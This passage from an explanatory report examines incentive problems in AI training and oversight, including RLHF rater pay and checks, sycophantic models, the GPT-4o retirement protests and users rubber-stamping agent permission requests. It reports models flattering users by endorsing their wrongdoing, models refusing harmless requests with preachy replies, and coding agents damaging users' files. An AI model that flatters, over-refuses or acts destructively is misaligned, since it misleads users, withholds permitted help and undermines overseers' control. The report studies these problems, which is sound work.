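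An analyst who names an arena should therefore say what would change the behaviour. If the Socialist leaders kept Fagerholm in the race because they feared their own activists, they would have withdrawn him had those activists been more obedient. If they kept him in because they thought he could win, a reliable forecast of the second round would have persuaded them to withdraw him. If the tester fears for her career, she should speak more freely when she can report anonymously or has already accepted a job elsewhere. A company could check this by giving a random half of its testers an anonymous form. If the two halves raised the same number of doubts, and the testers trusted the form, the career explanation would be hard to defend. An analyst could still propose loyalty to the team as the real reason, but would then have to make a new prediction.

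### Habit, norms, loyalty and motivated belief

Tsebelis knows that people act from habit or by mistake, but sets these explanations aside. He argues that mistakes cannot happen often because people who recognise one will presumably correct it. This argument is more convincing when people see the results of their actions quickly and clearly. Users exposed the April update's flattery within days, but a harm that builds up over months of conversations might never produce a clear signal. The argument also requires people to have adequate information. If OpenAI's managers really didn't know that the model flattered people, they made an ordinary error, and we don't need another arena to explain their decision.

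A tester may stay silent out of habit, without weighing the consequences. After writing "no further issues" at the bottom of fifty reports, she may write it on the next one because she always does. The consequences of speaking up could change a great deal before she noticed. A direct question about flattery on the report form might break the habit without changing the risks to her career.

Norms and loyalty are harder to separate from payoffs. A tester may follow an unwritten rule that only senior people object to a launch. If she fears disapproval, an analyst can count that disapproval as part of her payoff, like a bad review. But if she thinks objecting would be presumptuous, she may stay silent even when nobody could find out that she had objected. In either case, seeing a respected junior colleague object might change her mind. A tester who is loyal to her team may also keep quiet on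 an anonymous form, because her report would still spoil a launch her friends had worked on for months. She would probably be more candid about another team's model.

Motivated belief, the tendency to believe what is convenient, undermines the tester example more seriously. The example assumes that the tester notices a problem and then decides whether to report it. But if the problem would threaten a launch that everyone wants, she may persuade herself that the model is only being friendly. She still accepts the rule against flattery and sincerely thinks the model follows it. Anonymity won't help, because she has no doubt to report. It might help to have her judge the answers before she knows which model wrote them or when the company plans to release it.

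The remedies therefore differ even though the silence looks the same from outside:

| Why the tester is silent | What should make her speak | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fear for her career | An anonymous form she trusts | A reminder of the rule |
| Habit | A direct question about flattery | A lower career risk |
| Loyalty to her team | Reviewing another team's model | An anonymous form |
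| Motivated belief | Judging answers before she knows what is at stake | An anonymous form |

People can have several of these reasons at once, and one can turn into another. A tester who first keeps quiet out of fear for her career may later do so out of habit, or come to believe that there was nothing to report. Removing the career risk at that point might change very little.

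## What leads paid raters to depart from their instructions, and what corrects it?

A rater leaves a record of every comparison she makes, so a company has more ways to check her than it has to check a tester who keeps quiet about a doubt. Researchers have also had more data to study. A rater may depart from her instructions to save effort, by clicking without reading or by letting a chatbot choose. She may also report a preference she doesn't hold to change how the model behaves. The evidence that raters depart from their instructions to save effort is much stronger than the evidence that they do so to influence the model.

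### Pay, deadlines and insecurity

Some rating work pays very well. In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But rates vary widely, even for similar work. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covers jobs open to US residents on 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for experts in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. A job board compiled these figures from advertisements, and raters may take home less. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports that US data workers complain of unpaid training and waiting for work, among other things.

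Raters also can't count on the work lasting. A rater who goes by Katya describes her experience in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026, in Chinese). She joined a project at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, and installed monitoring software on her computer. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. When Mercor offered her another job, rating chatbot conversations, she accepted at once and worked until she had to sleep. *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI to Do* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Mercor also dismissed thousands of data labellers in 2025, then rehired them for a similar project at considerably lower pay.

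Job insecurity weakens the threat of dismissal, even for raters who need the money, because a rater who expects the project to end soon has less to lose. Suppose losing her place costs a rater $15 for every hour she would have worked on the project. If she expects another 400 hours, she risks $6,000 by skimming, but if she expects the project to end within days and thinks she has 20 hours left, she risks $300.

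Time limits create a more direct conflict. A communications expert who goes by Victoria describes one in Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Soon after she began working for a leading AI laboratory through a broker, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she could no longer earn anything from tasks that ran over. The rater in the earlier example takes four minutes to read a comparison carefully. If her client paid nothing for tasks that took more than three minutes, she would earn nothing by reading carefully, even though her instructions would still be to read both answers.

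The Dutch research organisation SOMO points out that crowdwork platforms pay for each task only if the client approves of the work. A rater who isn't sure what the client wants therefore has a reason to guess which ratings it will approve of, whatever she thinks of the answers.

These accounts come mostly from journalists, unions and campaigners, and satisfied raters may be less likely to talk to them. But the complaints recur. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for the platform Outlier and its competitors, also reports that they earn less for overtime.

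Companies monitor raters closely, but they can easily track only raters' time. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman said, without giving a number, that it had caught some of them doing so (Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*). When a contractor does this, the company pays a human expert's rate for the opinion of an AI judge that nobody at the company chose or wrote instructions for.

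The closest thing to a measured rate comes from a different task, summarising medical abstracts. *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne gave this task to 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used an AI model. The share among raters could be much lower, because chatbots save more effort on a summary than on a click, and these workers were monitored less than Mercor's contractors are. But AI models have improved a great deal since then, which makes them more tempting to use and their use harder to detect.

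Poor conditions could also affect raters who are trying to do a good job. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress shifts what raters reward, perhaps towards answers that offer immediate comfort. If a whole team works under the same strain, their ratings may all shift in the same direction. Averaging the ratings wouldn't remove that error, and checks for disagreement would miss it. This is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, with much less from people who compare answers.

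### Checking work that often has no right answer

Expert checks can catch raters who skim, but they take many comparisons when careful people often disagree about which of two answers is better. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer the first answer and 30% the second, and the expert is as likely as any of them to prefer the first. A careful rater will then agree with the expert 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), only slightly more often than the 50% expected of a rater who tosses a coin.

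*How Humans Help LLMs* uses four sets of real preference data to estimate how many comparisons an expert would have to check to test a rater. In three of them, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 comparisons per rater to bring the chance of error down to a reasonable level. If a rater makes 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert would have to check several hundred every week. The company could have the expert do the rating instead, but someone would then need to check the expert. The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because most of its comparisons had a clear winner.

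The paper proposes a self-consistency check instead. The company shows a rater some comparisons twice and counts how often she gives the same answer. Suppose she reads a share $\eta$ of the comparisons carefully and guesses the rest. The chance that her two answers match is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where $\delta$ allows for careful raters who change their minds. If $\delta$ is 0.02, the value used in the paper's main simulations, a rater who reads everything matches herself 99% of the time. One who reads 60% of the comparisons matches herself about 79% of the time. The difference is easy to see after a few dozen repeats, and no expert is needed. It also doesn't matter whether her taste differs from other people's.

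The self-consistency check relies on careless raters guessing at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer, or always the more flattering one, would also give the same ratings on a repeat, so consistency can show that a rater is following some rule but not that she is following the manual.

Golden questions, which are rating tasks with known answers mixed in with ordinary tasks, can catch some of these raters. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends questions that have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. The researchers find candidates by running unrated comparisons through an existing reward model and keeping those on which it is most confident. For the tenth of comparisons on which the model was most confident, its choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they tried. They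 suggest that experts then review the candidates. A simpler method is to reuse items on which earlier labellers agreed strongly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used this method to find four test questions for a study of people labelling interview quotes.

The golden questions paper also reports an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for studies. Some of its test questions were real comparisons chosen by the reward model. Others told the rater what to click, for example "Please select the first option", as surveys often do. The researchers compared the accuracy on ordinary questions of people who got every test question right and people who missed at least one. The gap in accuracy was larger with the real comparisons, which suggests that they are better at identifying careless raters, probably because a rater who skims can still spot an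 instruction to click the first option. The experiment doesn't show that golden questions make anyone more careful, because it compares people who passed with people who failed.

Using a reward model to choose the questions has its own risk. If earlier raters favoured flattery, a model trained on their ratings may score the flattering answer as almost certainly right. The company would then penalise raters who follow the manual, unless the experts who review the candidate questions notice the error. Requiring near-certain answers also excludes close calls, such as whether a warm comment on a bad haiku is honest enough. A rater may take care only where she expects to be checked, like the tester whose bonus depended on scripted hours.

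### What a bonus has to pay for

Once a company can measure care, even roughly, it can pay for it. Say careful raters get 95% of golden questions right and careless ones 70%, and that taking care over a batch of work costs a rater $10 in time and effort. The company pays a bonus $b$ if she passes a test made up of golden questions. Taking care is worth it to her if

$$b \times (P_{\text{careful}} - P_{\text{careless}}) > 10$$

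where each $P$ is her chance of passing. The required bonus depends on how well the test separates the two kinds of rater:

| Test | Careful rater passes | Careless rater passes | Bonus must exceed | Average bonus paid to a careful rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 right | 98.4% | 10.7% | $11.40 | $11.22 |
| 18 of 20 right | 92.5% | 3.5% | $11.25 | $10.40 |
| 5 of 5 right | 77.4% | 16.8% | $16.51 | $12.78 |

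With five questions instead of twenty, the company has to offer a bonus almost 50% larger, and a careful rater still misses it nearly a quarter of the time through bad luck. A rater who is saving for a deposit, as Katya was, may decide that such an uncertain bonus isn't worth the effort. The company would then have to offer even more.

The rater can also choose a level of care between the two considered so far. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy costs her 40 cents of effort, so that going from 70% to 95% costs the same $10 as before. The company offers a bonus of $11.50 for getting at least 17 of 20 right. At 95% accuracy she passes 98.4% of the time and gains $1.32 on average. At 90% she passes 86.7% of the time but saves $2 of effort, so her average gain rises to $1.97. At 85% she fails often enough that it falls to $1.45. She therefore settles at about 90%, although the company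 designed the bonus to make 95% worthwhile.

The company can stop this by raising the pass mark to 18. With the same bonus, her best choice is then to aim for about 95%. But a careful rater then fails about once in 13 batches, instead of once in 63. To keep her from easing off, the company has to set the pass mark close to the quality it wants, and luck then decides more of the results.

Both of the studies by Liu and his co-authors prove a general version of this problem. They measure what a company loses by having to judge quality from $n$ checks. If raters chose their effort without regard to the test, the chance of a wrong verdict would shrink exponentially as $n$ grew, and a moderate number of questions would almost eliminate it. But raters ease off as the test becomes more reliable, because a good rater can then afford to be a little less good. With an all-or-nothing bonus, the loss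 therefore shrinks only in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

Taken literally, this means that a company with 25 golden questions per rater needs about 75 to halve its loss and about 1,140 to cut it to a tenth. The larger number is impractical because a week's work is only 1,000 comparisons. The golden questions paper recommends a few tens, or up to a hundred, which keeps the cost reasonable but leaves a loss that better statistics can't remove.

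A company can do better by paying a little for every correct golden answer. Moving from 70% to 95% accuracy means five more correct answers out of 20, so slightly over $2 for each would cover the $10 cost of care. Every extra point of accuracy earns the rater the same amount, and there is no pass mark she can let her accuracy slip to. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that with this contract the company's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of golden questions. Starting from 25 questions, the company would need 250 to cut its loss to a tenth, instead of 1,140. The paper also proves that no other kind of contract improves on that rate. However, even a careless rater would earn $28 in bonuses, so the company would have to lower her basic pay to compensate. Minimum wage laws or competition for raters may prevent this.

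The slow rates depend on raters disliking risk. If a rater cared only about her average earnings, an unlucky week would not bother her, and the company could reach the ideal result with per-answer pay and very few checks. But people who don't know if they will have work next week seem unlikely to care only about their average earnings. A company that offered steadier work might therefore need smaller bonuses for the same quality, although neither study tests this. The studies' evidence for the contracts comes from proofs and from simulations with assumed costs and benefits, not from raters working under different pay terms.

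### Raters who want to steer the model

The bonus models assume that raters don't care how the AI turns out. Some raters might care a great deal, especially about politics, religion or how cautious an AI should be. Such raters could read every word and still misreport what they think.

Suppose a company asks three raters how cautious its model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and uses the mean of their answers. The raters want 2, 4 and 9, so honest answers produce a caution level of 5. If the other two answer honestly, the first rater can lower the mean to 4.3 by saying 0, and the third can raise it to 5.3 by saying 10. Even the second, who wants only slightly less caution than 5, can get exactly 4 by saying 1. If all three keep adjusting to one another, they end up reporting 0, 2 and 10. The mean is then 4, and no rater can bring it closer to the level they want by changing only their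 own answer. The caution level is reasonable, but all three recorded answers misstate what the raters think.

If the company uses the median, the middle report, honest answers produce 4. The first rater can say 0 instead of 2, but the median is still 4. If she says anything above 4, she moves the result further from the 2 she wants. The same applies in reverse to the third rater. The median is strategyproof, which means nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

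The median achieves this by ignoring how strongly people feel. The third rater may want a 9 because she has worked with suicidal patients and thinks a less cautious model would put them in danger, while the other two have only mild preferences. The median would be 4 whether she said 9 or 5. A company that wants to learn from her would have to ask for her reasons, which no voting rule collects.

In RLHF, raters usually compare answers rather than scoring them with numbers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews research showing that common methods of training on these comparisons act like a voting rule called the Borda count, even when their designers didn't intend to choose a voting rule. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option earns a point for every option that the voter ranks below it.

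Say 100 raters judge three responses to the haiku: a candid one, a flattering one and a refusal to comment.

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Candid | Flattering | Refusal |
| 40 | Flattering | Refusal | Candid |

The candid response gets 120 points, the flattering one 140 and the refusal 40. The flattering response wins even though 60% of the raters prefer the candid one to it. A standard reward model trained on every pair equally often would rank the responses in the same order, because it is trained without rater identities and scores a response by how often it wins. The flattering response wins 70% of its comparisons and the candid one 60%.

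The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. Suppose the 40 raters in the second row actually think the candid response is second best. If they said so, it would earn 160 points and win. By ranking it last, they get the flattering response they prefer. This is possible because the comparison includes a refusal that nobody ranks first, so the engineers who choose which responses to compare can also affect the result.

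### The price of removing the temptation

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who may misreport their preferences to influence how the finished model behaves. Each rater cares about certain features of the responses and judges a fixed set of comparisons, but can answer as if she had different tastes. They show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can gain by misreporting. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make one of these methods produce a model that is almost arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole.

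Making the method strategyproof can produce a worse model, and more data wouldn't help. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, raters' average satisfaction under any strategyproof method can be $k$ times lower than under the best possible model, where $k$ is the number of raters. The method might achieve a third of the possible satisfaction with three raters, and a fortieth with 40, the number of contractors OpenAI hired for InstructGPT.

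The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. Under that theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or only choose between the same two options. Everyone else may hate the result if the rule always follows one rater, and both options may be terrible if it considers only two. These are worst cases, and a group of raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

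The median avoided this problem because the caution scale has a natural order and each rater had a favourite point on it. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to many features. Their method estimates each rater's tastes from her own comparisons, with a margin of error. It then works out the range of medians those margins allow for each feature, and trains the model that does best under the least favourable medians. A rater can still gain a little by misreporting, but the limit on that gain shrinks as she makes more comparisons. Under the paper's assumptions, four times as many comparisons would halve it.

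The method requires the company to record who made each comparison and to collect enough comparisons from each rater to estimate her tastes. It also assumes that the company can adjust every feature independently, for example by making the model more cautious without making it less helpful. That is often impossible, because a model that refuses more dangerous requests will usually refuse some harmless ones too. It isn't clear how much of the guarantee would still hold in that case.

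Researchers seem so far to have modelled strategic misreporting by paid raters but not observed it. Kleine Buening and colleagues write only that labellers "might systematically misreport preferences". The known cases of misconduct, such as the contractors who used AI to critique AI, are attempts to save effort. A rater also has little to gain from steering a model. Katya was one of several hundred people on her first project, and nobody told her whose model she was training or what it was for. Even if she had strong views about that company's chatbot, she wouldn't have known that she was influencing it.

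A strategic answer looks exactly like a sincere one, so the lack of observed cases is not strong evidence that raters never try to steer a model. The risk is probably greatest when a small group of experts rates a politically sensitive topic and knows which model it is training. Companies that hire fewer, better-paid specialists may therefore have more reason to worry about steering than those that hire thousands of anonymous crowdworkers.

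### Paying people to say what they think

A company could also change what raters earn from honesty and leave the voting rule alone. Simply rewarding agreement can fail, as in the earlier example of two raters who both click the longer answer. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, proposed a more subtle payment. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. A person who chooses answer $j$ is paid according to

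$$\ln\frac{x_j}{\bar{y}_j} + \alpha\sum_k x_k \ln\frac{y_k}{x_k}$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of people who chose answer $k$, $y_k$ is the share this person predicted, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the predictions. The first part rewards people whose answer is more common than the group predicted. The second part, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards accurate predictions.

If 60% of raters choose the candid haiku response but the average prediction was 45%, each of them scores about 0.29 on the first part. If the other 40% choose flattery and the average prediction for it was 52%, each of them loses about 0.26. The score depends on how an answer's actual share compares with its predicted share, so an answer that 90% of raters choose earns nothing on the first part if everyone predicted 90%.

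Raters do best by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A rater who prefers candour will expect it to be more popular than a rater who prefers flattery would. She therefore sees candour as the answer whose popularity others are most likely to underestimate. Prelec proved that honest answers form an equilibrium when the group is large enough and its members start from the same general beliefs about the population.

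These conditions are hard to meet in rating work. Many people would have to rate the same pair of responses and make a prediction as well as a choice, which takes time that rushed raters don't have. Honesty is also not the only equilibrium, so raters could in principle settle on some other pattern. And the payment works only on people who care more about the money than about the model, so a $5 bonus won't change the answer of a rater who would give up $100 to make a chatbot favour her political party.

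Other researchers have adapted auction-style payments to RLHF so that telling the truth is in each person's interest. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them often impractical. That objection is fair when it applies to charging members of the public for their votes, but less convincing for raters, whom companies already pay. Still, calculating a payment from one person's effect on the finished model would be much harder than paying a bonus for golden questions.

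### When there is no settled preference to report

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that even careful, honest raters often have no preference to report, although all these remedies assume that they do. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and psychologists have found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention. If the same is true of rating, stronger incentives will produce more effort but not better information about what people value.

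Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same person gave to similar items on a 100-point scale, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations with human scores, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (about 20%). In PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 pairs were inconsistent (about 36%). The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. This is much higher than the overall 20%, probably because a minority of raters supplied a large share of the consistent pairs.

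Some raters gave very different scores to similar items. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two differently worded requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, scoring one 100 for harm and the other 0.

The inconsistency also affects safety judgments. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Because these errors don't fully cancel out, a company that averages everyone's ratings may get a more permissive model. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

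Carelessness could explain much of this inconsistency. Someone who rates the same greeting 10, then 50, then 100 may be moving the slider just to finish the task. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, and that inconsistency depended on the wording and type of content. Both findings count against inattention as the only cause. But the Prolific experiment with golden questions suggests that raters can pay attention to an obvious check and skim the rest. Raters who skim are also especially likely to react to surface wording.

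The finer breakdown is weaker evidence. Of the 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave different scores to exactly the same exchange, the researchers classified 57% as showing no real opinion and 32% as showing one constructed on the spot. But they separated these categories largely by content, counting an inconsistency as a lack of opinion if the exchange gave people nothing to have an opinion about. The percentages therefore partly describe what the exchanges were about. The analysis of wording in PluriHarms also rests on only three pairs of equivalent requests, though these produced 281 observations.

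The randomised pay test for an incentive conflict could distinguish between the two explanations, as long as raters didn't know which items would repeat. If raters who were paid more for careful work became much more consistent, lack of effort was the problem. If they hardly changed, many of them probably had no settled view.

The distinction matters for self-consistency checks. Suppose a careful rater reads everything but changes her mind on 15% of difficult comparisons when they are repeated. A company that assumed a $\delta$ of 0.02 would conclude that she had skipped about 29% of her work, and might withhold her bonus or dismiss her. She could protect herself by always applying a simple rule, but her judgments would become less useful as they became more consistent. It would be safer to count repeats toward bonuses only when the comparison has a clear winner, and to let raters report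 no preference on the others.

### Do AI judges remove the conflict?

Companies that replace raters with an AI judge avoid many of the problems above, because the judge needs no wage, has no quota to hurry for and can compare answers at any hour. They also no longer need golden questions to check that it has read the text. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) questions in its title whether such judgments are any good. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people who use AI judges still assume that human ratings measure something stable. If engineers fit a judge to hurried or unsettled ratings, it will quickly reproduce them.

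The same contractors are among the people who tell the judge what to look for. On her first project, Katya and several hundred others wrote questions users might ask a chatbot, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid billions of dollars for this kind of work because tasks like writing an advertisement have no automatic test of quality.

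A contractor who writes such a list faces the same conflict between careful work and pay. Suppose a good list takes her four hours, but she is paid for three. She might leave out the rule that the answer must mention the haiku's missing syllables, because it is the hardest to put into words. An AI judge would then apply her incomplete list to every answer it scores, whereas a rater who skims one comparison spoils only one record. Because the judge would apply the list consistently, a self-consistency check would not detect the omission.

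A list of criteria is much easier to inspect than thousands of clicks. An expert can read it in a few minutes and see what is missing. A company could also have two people independently write lists for the same task, then look at the answers on which the resulting judges disagree. These checks make the effort problem more manageable, as long as someone has time to do them.

An automated judge does less to prevent departures by the people in charge of the checking. If a product manager wants the judge to give more credit for warmth, he can have one sentence of its instructions changed, which would affect every later score. With human raters, he would have had to rewrite the manual and hope that hundreds of people followed it. The change to the judge's instructions would at least be in writing, and an evaluator could find it by comparing versions if the company kept them and let the evaluator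 see them.

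## Why do users reward flattery and switch off safeguards?

Users have no wage, quota or manual, so a company can't use bonuses and golden questions to keep them careful, as it can with raters. Acting against a safety goal can still get them a more pleasant answer, spare them interruptions or save them an hour of work. Sometimes this harms them later, and sometimes it harms a colleague or customer who had no say.

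### Advice that takes the user's side

People tend to like an adviser who agrees with them, even when the advice makes a quarrel harder to mend. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum members had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

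The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real dispute of their own and discussed it with a flattering or a critical model for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering adviser compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale:

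| | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" adviser (801 people) | Real dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

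The flattering adviser made people more sure of themselves and less willing to apologise, yet they rated it more highly. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those with the critical adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the flattering one. Flattery therefore also harms the other person, who never used the model and is less likely to get an apology.

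The live chat is the most realistic experiment, but nobody knows who was right in those disputes, so some participants may have deserved the support. The experiments also had no neutral adviser, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from critical advisers making people doubt themselves. The researchers measured what people intended to do after a single exchange, which is weaker evidence than their behavior over the following months would be.

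Much of this looks like ignorance. Participants often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", which suggests they didn't know it was flattering them. But a user who does know may still prefer flattery because she enjoys it now and pays for it later. Suppose a flattering reply is worth 3 to her today and costs her 4 next week, when the quarrel is still going on. A candid reply is worth 1 today and costs nothing later. If she gives next week's cost a weight of $w$, she prefers flattery when

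$$3 - 4w > 1$$

which is true whenever $w$ is below 0.5. If she cared about next week as much as today, she would choose candour. A company could separate the two explanations by offering a reply labelled "takes your side" and another labelled "explains how the other person may see it". Users who picked the first with the label in front of them could hardly be unaware of what they were getting.

A thumbs-up records how the user feels today, and one click changes the model so little that she has no reason to consider its effect on other users. Developers can give such clicks less weight in training, as OpenAI says it has done since the April 2025 update. They can also ask the user again a week later. But someone who asked about a quarrel and never heard the other side may still be happy with the advice, so it would be better to ask whether the two people are speaking again than whether the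 answer was good. Cheng and colleagues recommend training for long-term outcomes and auditing models for sycophancy before release, but they tested neither.

Two simpler remedies failed in testing. Neither giving a flattering reply a neutral tone nor telling participants that an AI wrote it significantly weakened its effect on their judgment. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

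### The users who wanted GPT‑4o back

By 2026 the remaining users of GPT‑4o had had many chances to hear that it flattered people. On 29 January OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice of the model's retirement and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The estimate assumes 100 million daily users, which seems low given that OpenAI had been aiming for a billion weekly users. The percentage also understates how much people liked the model, because only paying subscribers could still choose it and OpenAI seems to have counted all users.

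Some of these users protested by sending thousands of messages to the live chat of a podcast on which Altman was a guest, and a few tried to build their own versions of the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the day of the retirement. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts and found 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT‑4o. About 37% of these cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style or quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

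Attachment was also common in the first protest, in August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found it in 27% of 1,482 English-language posts, while 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks. One user ran a creative business with GPT‑4o as a "partner" and lost access to the model without notice. Another did not care whether the replacement was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes". The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and neither study can show how many protesters simply missed being flattered, because few people would give that as their reason.

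The protesters had a reasonable case. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people who are socially isolated or neurodivergent might benefit from practising conversation with a friendly chatbot, although some users could grieve for it as they would for a friend. OpenAI admitted in the retirement announcement that the newer models still refused some requests unnecessarily and gave "overly cautious or preachy responses". In September 2025 it had also confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected. This may protect someone in a crisis, but it is exasperating for an adult who wants to talk about a bereavement with the model she chose. Some users also try to get round refusals, which may do no harm if the refusal was a mistake but can be dangerous if it was justified.

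An adult's choice deserves most respect when she understands it and bears the consequences herself. For users of GPT‑4o, most of the risk was to their own judgment and wellbeing. It is less clear that they understood the choice, since many people in the experiments mistook flattery for objectivity.

OpenAI's newer models let users turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down. This may be a good compromise, because the harm in the experiments came from endorsing what people had done, regardless of tone. A company could offer a warm model that still disagrees with users. But an experiment with one reply can't show how months of companionship would affect them.

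### Why people stop reading approval requests

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands on someone's computer. Developers often make it ask for permission before it acts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how the person who answers is trying to finish her own work while supervising the program.

A user may stop reading approval requests because checking them takes her more time than it saves her. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proper check takes 10 seconds and one request in 1,000 would do damage that takes her an hour to repair. Checking saves her an average of 3.6 seconds per request, so she is better off just clicking "approve". If her colleagues would also lose five hours to the same damage, checking would save the group an average of 21.6 seconds per request and would be worth doing,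 but she would still spend 10 seconds to save herself 3.6.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people behave, which cover Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company's earlier figure was 93%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. A high approval rate alone is poor evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably safe and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

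In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is a more likely explanation for that drop than ignorance, because people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like within an afternoon. The drop may also partly reflect that testers who click quickly reached their fiftieth request sooner. The low starting rate is harder to interpret because the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk.

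People also give an AI agent more freedom as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions do so in over 40%. The rate at which users interrupt it also rises with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users therefore seem to let the program work and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each action. That can be sensible when a mistake is reversible, but stepping in is useless once the program has deleted the only copy of a file.

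Some users switch off safeguards to avoid repeated requests, but others can't make an informed decision however hard they try. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without being asked each time, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits anything hidden in that script.

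### Fewer requests, or better ones?

If the user in the earlier example saw only risky commands, of which one in 20 was dangerous, checking would save her an average of three minutes per request and she would have a good reason to read them. The modelling study *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that asking a tired person more often can make the result less safe. Here is an invented version, for an AI agent that performs 100 actions in a session:

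| Requests in the session | Share of dangerous actions the user is asked about | Share of these she catches | Share of all dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| 20 | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| 100 | 100% | 15% | 15% |

Twenty requests work best here only because the program is good at choosing which actions to ask about. If it chose 20 at random, the user would see a fifth of the dangerous actions and catch 12% of all the dangerous actions, fewer than if the program had asked about everything.

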